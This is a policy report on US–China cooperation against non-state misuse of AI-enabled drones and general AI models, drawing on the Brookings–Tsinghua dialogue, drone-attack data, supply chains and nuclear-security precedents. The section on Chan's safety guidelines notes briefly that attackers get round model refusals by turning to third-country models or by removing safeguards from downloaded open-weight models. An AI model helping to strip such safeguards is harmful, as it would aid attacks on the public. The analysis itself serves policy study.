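# Should the United States and China jointly keep AI-enabled weapons from non-state actors?

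## What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue proposed

Non-state actors are people and groups who do not act for a government, such as terrorist organisations, militias, criminal gangs and lone attackers. Some already fly cheap armed drones, and artificial intelligence (AI) may let them do more with these. An AI-enabled weapon uses AI for functions such as navigation or target recognition, whether or not a person chooses what to hit. An autonomous weapon, a narrower term, can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The United States and China lead the world in AI and compete over its military uses, but neither gains if terrorists acquire AI-enabled weapons. A group of American and Chinese experts has met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, and in early 2026 some of its members proposed that their governments cooperate against the misuse of AI by non-state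 actors.

The proposal has two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to keep weapons from non-state actors by controlling drones, their parts and the software that guides them. The other is to stop these groups from misusing general AI models, such as the chatbots and coding agents that anyone can rent, to plan attacks, break into networks or make pathogens. A rule that serves one aim may not help with the other.

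### An unofficial channel

The experts meet in a Track II dialogue, the diplomatic term for regular unofficial talks between specialists and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a participant on the American side, defended the format in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). He said participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt the ideas or walk away. Serving officials, he added, rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours.

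The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run the talks. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation provided funding, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, later headed the American team. The two sides had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to the CISS report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

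The dialogue's founders were concerned with conflict between states rather than with terrorists. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, explained why at a public event in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). He argued that two rivals building up military AI without talking might misread each other and drift into a war that neither wanted. He also argued that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two powers and spread to others, and hoped that norms on AI might do the same. The two sides exchanged memos on how AI systems fail and played war games, sometimes in mixed teams. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the scenarios, took care that nobody could tell whose system had caused the accident.

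### Two meanings of "autonomous weapon"

Early on, the participants found that they lacked shared definitions. Each team wrote its own glossary, and the two sides compared the results instead of trying to merge their vocabularies.

The American team, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), took its definition of an autonomous weapon system from a Pentagon directive. The directive defines it as a weapon system that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes systems that a person supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without that person. The team did not present any of its definitions as official.

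The Chinese team, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), relied on a paper that China submitted in 2022 to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. That paper divides the weapons into two classes. An "unacceptable" system has at least five traits:

- It is lethal.
- It runs its whole mission without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
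- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

An "acceptable" system may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, allows intervention at any time and complies with the laws of war. China would prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones.

The difference matters for non-state actors. Suppose a group launches a drone that picks out people by camera, and the operator can still call it back. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon. On a literal reading of the Chinese text, it is not "unacceptable", because someone can stop it, but it is not "acceptable" either if the group uses it against civilians. China wrote these classes with armies in mind. The drone fits better under "intelligent weapons", another entry in the Chinese glossary, which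 covers arms whose AI and sensors give them some ability to recognise, track and attack targets.

### What the two sides had said about non-state actors

Nobody on the panel at the January 2025 event mentioned non-state actors or terrorists. Kahl named one area of agreement on the use of AI, that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. He noted that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had endorsed this principle in Lima in November 2024. Speaking of relations between the two countries, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said that scholars in the dialogue regarded the governance of AI-enabled weapons, particularly autonomous ones, as paramount.

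Evidence of a shared concern dates back to December 2020, when the leaders of the two teams published a pair of essays, Fu and Allen's *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). Allen's essay lists several concerns on which the experts agreed, including the spread of AI-enabled weapons and "the potential for non-state actors to exploit such systems". Fu warned that AI spreads easily and could reach hackers who would endanger public security. Allen cautioned that the shared understandings reflected the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

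The concern came without a plan for addressing it. Allen set out three points that both teams affirmed, but none of them was about restricting who can obtain AI-enabled weapons. The points were that these weapons should comply with international law, that they should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the two sides should keep talking.

### Chan's proposal

A plan of sorts arrived in early 2026 with a collection of four essays by members of the two delegations. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China Center, wrote the lead essay, Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, building on remarks that Kahl had made at the most recent round. Its central idea is "malicious uplift": AI can speed up what an attacker already does, and it can give people without money or expertise abilities that once belonged to states. Chan lists seven dangers:

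1. stronger cyberattacks
2. deepfakes and misinformation
3. phishing, in which an attacker impersonates someone the victim trusts
4. help in making biological or chemical weapons
5. collecting public data to choose targets
6. planning and rehearsing attacks
7. autonomous weapons

Chan discusses autonomous weapons last, in one sentence about small, cheap drones or robots that could find, track and strike targets by themselves. Biology has its own section. In each of the other six cases, the danger lies mainly in what a person can do with AI software, and Chan's remedies follow from that. American and Chinese companies develop and operate the great majority of the leading models, so the two governments have some influence over what those models will help users do.

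The three other authors broadly support the idea. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings endorses Chan's measures but doubts that anyone can verify controls on AI the way inspectors verify those on traditional weapons. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, argues that the danger is greatest where oversight of new capabilities is weak, and sets out conditions under which cooperation could work. Zheng Lefeng, also from the Chinese side, compares the problem with nuclear non-proliferation and concludes that cooperation between two countries will not be enough.

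An example helps show how far Chan's three measures reach. A group obtains a small drone and loads it with software that recognises a certain type of vehicle. The software runs on a computer inside the drone, so the drone needs no link to an AI company or a pilot as it approaches its target.

#### Common safety guidelines

Under this measure, the two governments would coordinate rules for releasing AI models, including which behaviour to restrict, which uses count as high-risk, and what guardrails to place on answers about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The companies would have to build those limits into their products. Chan wants American and Chinese models to refuse the same requests to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker refused by one country's models turns to a laxer model from the other. In a May 2026 interview with Ryan Hass, the director of the China Center, Chan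 described the guidelines as nonbinding and aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*).

An attacker can get round such guidelines in two ways. One is to use a model from a third country, which is why Zheng considers purely bilateral approaches vulnerable. The other, probably more serious, is to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that users can modify such a model without its developer's knowledge or control, and that almost all Chinese models are open. Even if a company followed the guidelines when releasing a model, a user could remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

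The guidelines would not affect the drone in flight, because nobody is sending requests to a company's model at that stage. They could matter earlier, if the group asked a frontier model to write or adapt the recognition software. Even then, the guardrails that Chan names cover cyber, chemical and biological help, not code for spotting vehicles in a video. The two governments could add weapon-building to the list of high-risk uses, but companies would then have to distinguish the attacker's request from a traffic-camera engineer's, since the software is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses).

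#### Sharing information on threat actors

Under this proposal, government agencies and industry groups in both countries would tell each other about attempts to misuse AI models. Chan suggests that they exchange examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and the possible individuals or groups involved. Sharing would help because a group that works across borders may leave a few traces in each country that look harmless until someone puts them together, and a company cannot prepare for a technique it has never seen. Chan cites earlier cooperation between the two countries on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, but concedes that it was limited. By May the proposal had become more cautious, with Chan speaking of sharing "categories of threat actors" and no longer mentioning individuals or groups.

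Of the three measures, this one is the most likely to produce a warning before the drone takes off. If members of the group had questioned a commercial chatbot about guidance software, the company could report the pattern, and an agency in the other country might recognise it. But a group that downloaded ready-made recognition software, or ran an open-weight model on its own computer, would leave no prompts to share. Purchases of motors, cameras and airframes might be a better sign that someone is building drones, but Chan's list does not include them.

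#### Emergency communication channels

The two governments would also set up formal and informal crisis communication lines and maintain them through regular exchanges about new risks. Chan worries about "spoofing", in which a non-state group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the work of the other, so that the victim retaliates against the wrong party. A direct line would let the two sides clarify the source of the attack before the crisis escalates.

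Chan does not say what officials would tell each other on such a line. Qi gives some detail in the June 2026 CISS report, but for accidents with military AI. Qi wants officials to use the channel to establish whether an anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading, and to leave blame for later. Each side would share the time window, the sector affected, how confident it is about the source, any signs of spoofing, and the steps it has taken to contain the damage.

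In the drone case, the line would be useful only after the attack, and only if one government suspected the other. If the drone hit an American ship in Asia and investigators found Chinese parts in the wreckage, Beijing could help trace the parts, or at least deny involvement quickly and privately. If a militia used the same drone against a rival in a civil war, neither government would have reason to call.

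None of the three measures would keep the drone itself out of the group's hands. That would take controls on the sale of drones and components, or on the circulation of targeting software, and Chan proposes neither. Zheng comes nearest of the four authors, naming AI-enabled weapons in terrorist operations as a particular concern and calling for limits on "enabling inputs" as well as on AI capabilities, but does not say which inputs. Kahl, in a companion collection from the dialogue, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, points out that hardware controls would be hard to write partly because an observer can hardly distinguish a drone that carries AI software from one that does not.

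### From weapons to models

Later statements from the same circle have shifted further towards cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the May interview, Chan named the dangers as cyberattacks, strikes on critical infrastructure and biological weapons, but did not include autonomous weapons. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", a remark that MacCarthy and Schonander quote. Bessent was talking about models, not arms. On the podcast in July, Edelman said both countries clearly feared these capabilities reaching non-state actors, and gave biological weapons and hacking as examples.

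The June report from CISS shows the same pattern on the Chinese side. Xiao singles out cyberattacks and biological risk, and warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, mentions AI that might "enable" terrorist organisations, but classes this as a non-military risk. Qi's essay on military AI covers the two countries' own forces and does not discuss non-state groups, although it repeats Beijing's call to avoid the "uncontrolled proliferation" of military AI.

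This change partly reflects the technology, since Fu and Allen were writing about military systems two years before ChatGPT brought general models to public attention. The dialogue's members had published only a brief statement of concern about terrorists obtaining weapons, so there was no developed plan to drop. The detailed proposals came later and mostly concerned access to models.

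## How non-state groups obtain and use drones and AI

Hundreds of non-state groups have attacked with drones in the past few years. In the best-documented cases, a person steered the drone or set its route before launch. There is no firm evidence that any of these groups has used a weapon that chose its own target. Terrorists use general AI models, but the clearest evidence is of their use for propaganda.

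### Four levels of autonomy

Drones depend on people to different degrees, and a scale of four levels makes the cases easier to compare:

1. Steered: a person flies the drone throughout, usually by watching video from its camera.
2. Preset: the drone flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch.
3. Homing: a person chooses the target, and the drone then follows and strikes it without further steering.
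4. Target-selecting: the drone searches an area and picks what to attack.

Only drones that select their own targets count as autonomous weapons under the American definition. AI matters most for homing and target-selecting drones, because they have to recognise objects. A homing weapon does not necessarily contain AI, since missiles were following heat and radar echoes decades before modern AI. A large group of drones does not necessarily use AI either, because each drone can have its own pilot.

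### How many groups use drones

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state groups attacked with drones at least once in the preceding five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025, and groups used drones in at least 17 countries that year. The total includes groups that attacked only once, so it shows how many groups have used drones but not how heavily they use them.

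*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) analyses 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. In Latin America, ACLED has counted roughly 670 armed-drone events involving criminal organisations since 2018, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*. More than 72% of those took place between January 2025 and August 2026.

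Counts of drone attacks vary widely by source. The Guardian reported that in Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333. Coding rules may explain part of the gap. When a drone strike happens alongside other fighting, ACLED classifies the whole event under the type that ranks highest in its hierarchy, so a strike during a gun battle can be recorded as a battle.

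Some counts also mix surveillance with attacks. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that ACLED lists 16 drone incidents involving Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), only ten of which were attacks. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026), which relies on information from governments, counts seven ISWAP drone attacks from January to October 2025, up from one in 2024. The sources give different numbers, but all show a steep rise.

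### Four cases on the scale

The Islamic State made armed commercial drones notorious in Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s. Pilots flew these small aircraft by remote control. ARES, a weapons research consultancy, said the group could get drones easily because the civilian market was booming. That market also supplied other armed groups in the region. ACLED's five-year count starts too late to include the Islamic State's drone campaign.

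The Houthis, who control north-western Yemen, have far greater range and the backing of a state. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* conservatively estimates that they launched more than 350 drone attacks on local and regional rivals before October 2023. They have since fired missiles and drones at ships and at Israel, up to 2,600 kilometres away. A pilot can rarely steer by video over such distances, so most of their long-range drones are probably programmed before launch. The Cipher Brief's *The Use of Drones in Unconventional Warfare* also associates non-state groups' long-range strikes with preset GPS coordinates.

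Some Houthi missiles can home in on their targets. In June 2025 a pro-government Yemeni force seized a shipment of more than fifty seeker heads, which help a missile find its target. Seekers are an old technology, however, so the seizure does not show that the Houthis have AI guidance. Yemeni businessmen and intelligence sources told The Century Foundation's researchers that cameras and guidance systems also arrive hidden in container cargo, but their account does not establish what software, if any, runs on them.

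In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, two groups have developed differently. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaida affiliate, carries out the most drone strikes in the region but has shown no new capability for over a year. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a rebel movement in northern Mali, strikes less often and more precisely. Both mostly use steered drones. The evidence of anything more advanced comes from two FLA operations:

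- Footage shows FLA operators "adjusting the lock" to hit a moving target a second time, as Lyammouri and Milnes put it. "Lock" could mean that software was following a target the operator had chosen, which would make the drone a homing weapon. It could also mean that a pilot kept the camera on the target by hand. Lyammouri and Milnes treat the footage as evidence of the operators' skill.
- In March 2026 the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Many reports called this a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes use the word too, but only for a large coordinated launch. They note that the attack does not meet the definitions of NATO or the US Department of Homeland Security, which require autonomous aircraft that communicate with each other in flight.

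Even basic facts about drone attacks can be uncertain. When Islamic State fighters attacked Niger's main military airfield in January 2026, sources disagreed about whether their drones had carried out strikes or had only been used for surveillance and to guide the attack. It is even harder to tell from such reports whether software chose the target.

Mexico's cartels use drones against one another and the state. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a dedicated unit of drone operators for surveillance and for attacks on rivals, according to Solace Global's *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). The consultancy also cites Mexican media reports that the authorities dismantle up to eight explosive drones a day in the state of Michoacán alone. The unit's name, Operadores Droneros, suggests that people steer the aircraft, and Solace Global's account gives no indication of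 AI use.

None of these cases involved a weapon that selects its own targets. Chan included autonomous weapons among the dangers from non-state groups, but only as something that progress in AI "may allow".

### Where the drones come from

Armed groups most often obtain drones by buying them on the open market. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) draws on a survey of governments by the UN and Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that examines weapons recovered in war zones. Between August 2022 and February 2023, officials from 21 states answered questions about how armed groups obtain drones.

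| Route | States reporting it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Commercial purchase | 14 |
| Cross-border trafficking | 11 |
| Illicit manufacture or modification | 10 |
| Supply by a state | 8 |
| Theft or loss from lawful owners | 5 |
| Capture or loss from security forces in use | 4 |
| Other | 4 |

The survey gives only a rough picture because states answered voluntarily, nobody verified their answers, and it counted failed attempts along with successful ones. The routes also overlap. States reported an average of 2.6 routes each, and nine of the ten that reported illicit manufacture also reported another route, most often buying parts.

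Non-state groups get drones from the commercial market, unlike their other weapons. Conflict Armament Research's *Point-Blank* concluded that jihadists in the central Sahel obtain most of their arms locally and by capturing them. At least a fifth of the weapons that authorities seized from them between 2015 and 2023 had been diverted from the stocks of eight African states. Better security at armouries would therefore do more to limit these groups' supply of rifles than their supply of drones.

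#### One supply chain, from factory to port

Century Foundation researchers reconstructed one Houthi supply chain with the help of businessmen whose own goods were seized along with the drone parts. A front company ordered the parts from several Chinese manufacturers, disguised them as commercial electronics, and shipped them in containers with legitimate goods. The shipping document described the cargo as "industrial equipment". Authorities seized the parts in a raid at the port of Aden in 2023. The researchers do not name the manufacturers or establish whether those companies knew who the real buyer was. In June 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned Ali Abd-al-Wahhab Muhammad al-Wazir and his businesses in China for procuring materials for Houthi weapons.

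This is one of four channels the researchers verified. The busiest runs directly from Iran by dhow, a traditional sailing vessel. Others pass through the Horn of Africa or run overland from ports in Oman and the United Arab Emirates. When the authorities block one channel, the managers in Yemen and Iran move the traffic to another. Some of the people who carry the goods do not know what they are carrying.

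#### Chinese and American components

Seizure records show a marked shift towards China as a source. The Century Foundation's database covers more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. Of the 40 items from 2015 to 2018, 37.5% came from Iran and 5% from China. Of the items from 2021 to 2025, 35% came from China and 21% from Iran. The type of cargo also changed, and in 2024 and 2025 more than 80% of the items were parts, materials or equipment for making weapons rather than finished arms. These shares include chemicals and other supplies as well as drone parts, and they cover only seized shipments.

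*Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), draws on more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. The parts carried the brands of companies based in at least 16 countries and territories, including China and the United States, according to passages quoted in The Jerusalem Post. CAR could link only 5% of them to Iranian production. Some had been made within the previous two years, which suggests that the buying networks are still active. The parts arrived with labels matching each one to a missile, and Rob Hunter-Perkins, CAR's head of research, called the packages "DIY kits" in AlTaher's *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026).

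The 21% and 5% figures for Iran are compatible because the first covers where whole items in a shipment originated, and the second covers who made the small parts inside them. An Iranian missile counts toward the 21% even if most of its electronics are foreign.

The evidence indicates that about a third of the items seized on the way to the Houthis were of Chinese origin, but there is no comparable figure for American goods. American brands appear among the components, but a brand does not show where a part was made or who resold it, and CAR has found counterfeits among such parts. The Chinese figure cannot be applied to the cartels or the Sahel groups, although the FLA has converted at least one type of Chinese-made surveillance drone for attack.

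Washington has blamed Chinese dealers in particular. Abdul Wahid reports in *US targets Chinese companies over drone components used by Hamas, Houthis* that it blacklisted ten Chinese companies over components in Houthi drones and five over drones that Hamas operated. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni think tank, says Chinese support reaches the Houthis mainly through Iranian intermediaries and smugglers. Beijing denies any wrongdoing.

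#### Sponsors and software

State sponsors can supply non-state groups with equipment and training that ordinary retailers cannot. The Houthis build drones and some missile parts themselves, but all their advanced weapons follow Iranian designs, and they still depend on Iran for guidance systems and other critical missile parts. Iran and its allies also provide training. In 2023, some 30 to 40 Houthi operatives took specialised drone and missile courses in Syria, and more than 70 technicians attended a single session in Iraq the next year. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) quotes ACLED as saying that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Such transfers complicate any agreement on non-state groups, because some governments want the groups they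 sponsor to have these weapons.

Software leaves the fewest traces because anyone can download open flight-control programs and image-recognition models without going through customs. The UN questionnaire had no category for free downloads, and a count of seized parts cannot include them. If AI guidance spreads this way, investigators may discover it only when they recover an intact drone and read its memory.

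### What groups do with general AI models

Evidence on non-state groups' use of chatbots and other general models comes mostly from governments' reports to the UN. In February 2026 the UN Security Council's monitoring team reported that terrorist groups were getting better at using AI, primarily for propaganda and recruitment, but did not regard this as "a step change in capability".

The monitoring team also recorded interest in more dangerous skills. Al-Qaida and the Islamic State were urging cyber experts to join them, and in 2025 British courts convicted one man who had instructions for making mustard gas and another who had tried to develop the poison ricin. The team did not attribute either case to AI, so these examples show only that some attackers want what Chan fears AI will provide.

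### Will AI guidance spread from Ukraine?

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Developers have responded with software that tracks a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone to it after the link fails. This technique, called homing, is the form of AI guidance that non-state groups are most likely to copy first.

There are good reasons to expect them to try. Extremist groups increasingly seek to copy the war's methods, according to an analysis from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Some of these methods have already reached Africa. The FLA has had fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a thin cable, since July 2025. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the time one Sahel group takes to adopt another's capability has shrunk to as little as two months. Groups also teach each other. Al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali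 branch are working with the Houthis to develop drones, according to ADF Magazine. Software would spread more easily than any of this because copying it costs nothing.

AI guidance could also replace training. It takes time to train a skilled pilot, and a drone that completes its own approach requires less skill to fly. This would matter most to lone attackers and small cells, who have no instructors or comrades to learn from.

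Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from their modelling that armed groups in the Sahel are probably short of drones rather than skill. JNIM increasingly prefers drones that drop explosives and return, because it can reuse them. A homing drone that crashes into its target would use up the stock the group is trying to save, which is one reason to expect homing drones to spread slowly among such groups.

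Groups in the Sahel also have little need to overcome jamming, because defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. Where jamming is a problem, drones can already avoid it without AI if they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to block.

Technical barriers hold back some groups as well. The Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur militant group that worries Beijing because it wants to fight in Xinjiang, is investing in drones. But one government told the UN that the group cannot make advanced ones, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*. The Houthis have experimented with hydrogen fuel cells for longer flights, but Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* suggests that cost, safety and technical difficulty may keep other groups from doing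 the same. AI guidance is cheaper to copy than a fuel cell, but it has to work with the right camera and computer on a moving aircraft.

Homing drones will probably appear first among well-supplied groups whose enemies jam their drones, and the Houthis fit that description better than JNIM or the cartels. Demand for homing drones will grow as more governments buy jammers. Drones that select their own targets are less useful to these groups, because the groups mostly attack bases, convoys and rivals, which a person can pick out in advance.

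The lack of confirmed cases offers only limited reassurance that none will occur soon. Rassler (2025), a terrorism researcher at the US Military Academy, argues that terrorist drone use stays fairly stable for long periods and then changes in bursts of rapid innovation. Lyammouri and Milnes add that a group usually prepares for months or years before it uses a new capability in an attack. They estimate that defenders who plan from past strikes are relying on information that is 18 months out of date.

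## Which controls could work, and what nuclear security teaches

Al-Qaida and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear weapons and failed. In the reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng credits three things with keeping such weapons from non-state actors. Governments tightly controlled the critical materials and technology. Export controls and nuclear security conventions made each state responsible for policing the institutions, companies and people on its territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left such groups little room to operate. This system developed around the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, although the treaty mainly concerned the conduct of states.

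Zheng warns against copying the nuclear system for AI, which is cheap, dual-use and thoroughly commercial. The comparison is still useful because some parts of that system have workable counterparts for drones, though others have none.

### Controlling materials

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a group that has only a design cannot build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount that could make a bomb. Producing either material takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide and that few states can afford. Governments have therefore been able to concentrate on a limited number of sites, where they count the material, guard it and investigate any loss.

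An AI-enabled drone has no ingredient comparable to fissile material. Its airframe, motors, battery and camera are ordinary goods that farmers and film crews also buy. Customs officers can at least seize these parts, and a group that loses a shipment has to replace it.

Computer chips are a closer match to fissile material, but only for the most capable AI models. Companies train these models on thousands of expensive chips in large data centres, and Chan notes that the most powerful clusters are in the United States and China. Drone guidance needs no such hardware. Limits on advanced chips would therefore do more to stop groups from training powerful models than to stop them from getting guided drones. Joint limits would also be awkward, because the United States has aimed its chip controls at China since 2022.

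Software is the hardest part to control. Police cannot recover an open-weight model the way they can recover stolen uranium, because everyone who downloads the model has a complete copy. If Washington and Beijing persuaded their companies to stop publishing the most dangerous models, they would affect only future releases. This would have little effect on drone guidance, which can rely on small recognition models already in circulation.

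#### What inspectors could check

Arms control usually depends on things that inspectors can see. O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the "large, distinctive physical footprints" of nuclear plants and other traditional arms facilities. This makes compliance harder to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but its members have never agreed on a verification system.

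The data centres that train frontier models are a partial exception, because they occupy big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could visit one to confirm that it exists and perhaps estimate its computing power, but they would not learn what a militia was running on a laptop.

O'Hanlon nevertheless considers some controls promising, such as screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA, the point at which a plan for a pathogen has to become a physical substance. Qi similarly argues that AI design tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. The equivalent for drones would be to check buyers of unusual quantities of flight controllers, thermal cameras or long-range radio links. Such checks could hinder a group that needs hundreds of drones, but would not stop a lone attacker who buys one in a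 shop.

#### Export controls on drones

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before selling listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. China matters most here because it makes most of the world's small commercial drones. In September 2023 its Ministry of Commerce began requiring licences for certain drones and for some engines, cameras and radio equipment. A year later it added infrared cameras, target-marking lasers and precise motion sensors to the list, and lifted temporary restrictions on some consumer models. It also banned exporting any unlisted civilian drone for terrorism, military use or the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

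The United States licenses armed drones as munitions. For civilian models, it follows a list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states that does not include China. The list covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. Many small quadcopters fall below these thresholds. In February 2023, the Commerce Department extended its controls on trade with Iran to ordinary electronic parts of the kind found in Iranian drones, including some foreign-made parts that depend on American technology.

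Some evidence suggests that the Chinese rules affect supply. Ukrainian manufacturers complained in 2023 that Chinese parts had become harder to get. But these manufacturers buy in bulk for a war between states, and there is little sign of a similar effect on non-state groups. Dozens of groups still made their first drone attacks in 2025, when both countries' rules were already in force. More might have done so without the rules, but the rules still left a good deal of supply open.

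The Houthi case suggests one reason. China's ban on sales for terrorism or military use works best when the exporter knows, or can find out, who the customer is. A front company ordered the parts seized at Aden. Chinese police and American sanctions officials might have exposed it by comparing what they knew about its owners, shipping agents and earlier orders. A longer list of controlled goods would not have exposed it. This exchange would resemble Chan's proposal for sharing information on threat actors, but it would cover buyers of parts instead of users of models.

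Manufacturers can also build limits into drones. DJI, the largest Chinese maker, used software in 2017 to block its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria, where the Islamic State was using them. Hobbyists and specialist firms sold ways to bypass such blocks, and a group that assembles a drone from separate parts can avoid the blocks altogether.

Wider restrictions would also burden lawful users. Qi argues that broad limits could hold back legitimate innovation and widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries, and wants controls to focus on clearly defined high-risk uses. Crop-spraying drones in West Africa share many parts with the drones that drop grenades there. This is a good reason to begin by restricting suspicious buyers and the most specialised components.

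### Placing duties on states

Every UN member has a legal duty to help keep nuclear weapons from non-state actors, so nuclear security does not depend on the goodwill of individual exporters. The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after investigators exposed the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Under the resolution, states must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for these actors to make, acquire or use such weapons. States must also account for and guard sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports.

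The resolution also covers "means of delivery", including unmanned systems, but only those specially designed to carry weapons of mass destruction. It therefore does not cover a quadcopter armed with a grenade, no matter how good its guidance software is.

Other Security Council measures come closer. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, obliges states to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. In Resolution 2370 (2017), the Council condemned the flow of arms to the Islamic State and al-Qaida, expressly including drones and their components. The United States and China voted for both resolutions, so each has already accepted a duty to keep armed drones from terrorists. In late 2023, the Council's counter-terrorism committee issued non-binding guiding principles on terrorist use of drones. Neither resolution sets out controls on drone parts as detailed as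 those in Resolution 1540 for nuclear material.

A new resolution could supply one, for example by requiring states to register large sales of certain parts and to investigate when those parts turn up in a weapon. Washington and Beijing can each veto such a text, so it would need the consent of both. It would also run into three difficulties that matter less for nuclear weapons:

- **Governments disagree about who is a terrorist.** The United States lists the Houthis and the Jalisco cartel as foreign terrorist organisations, but the UN's terrorism sanctions cover neither. Beijing considers the Turkistan Islamic Party to be the same organisation as the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which Washington removed from one of its own terrorist lists in 2020.
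- **Some states arm the groups themselves.** Since 2015 the Council has prohibited the supply of weapons to the Houthis, and Iran has supplied them anyway. No government is known to have given a terrorist group a nuclear weapon.
- **Many governments lack the means to comply.** An inspector who opens a container of motors and circuit boards needs training to recognise what they might become.

Zheng would work through the UN, where the United States and China could press for a clearer statement of what states must do to prevent the misuse of AI. Zheng suggests starting with two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly limited both to non-military matters, so they could address the misuse of general models, but rules on armed drones would have to come from elsewhere.

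#### What Washington and Beijing did together

The United States and China have worked together on this kind of problem before. At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in 2010, China offered to set up a nuclear security training centre, and the two governments signed an agreement on it the next year. China built the centre in Beijing, and the United States supplied much of the equipment. The centre opened in March 2016 with room to train about 2,000 people a year. Trainees practise guarding nuclear sites, measuring nuclear material and detecting smuggling.

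The two countries also removed weapons-grade uranium from some civilian reactors. China had built small research reactors at home and supplied others to Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria. Each ran on about a kilogram of uranium enriched to around 90%. American and Chinese scientists designed a replacement core that used low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. They converted a reactor near Beijing in 2016, then helped convert the reactors in Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018. China took back the old fuel from both African reactors.

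The three cores together held about 3 kilograms, far less than the IAEA's figure for one bomb. The benefit was greater than the weight suggests, because some of the material was poorly protected. The Nigerian reactor stood on a university campus in the north of the country, where the jihadist group Boko Haram had carried out attacks. After the conversion, the university still had a working reactor but no material worth stealing for a bomb.

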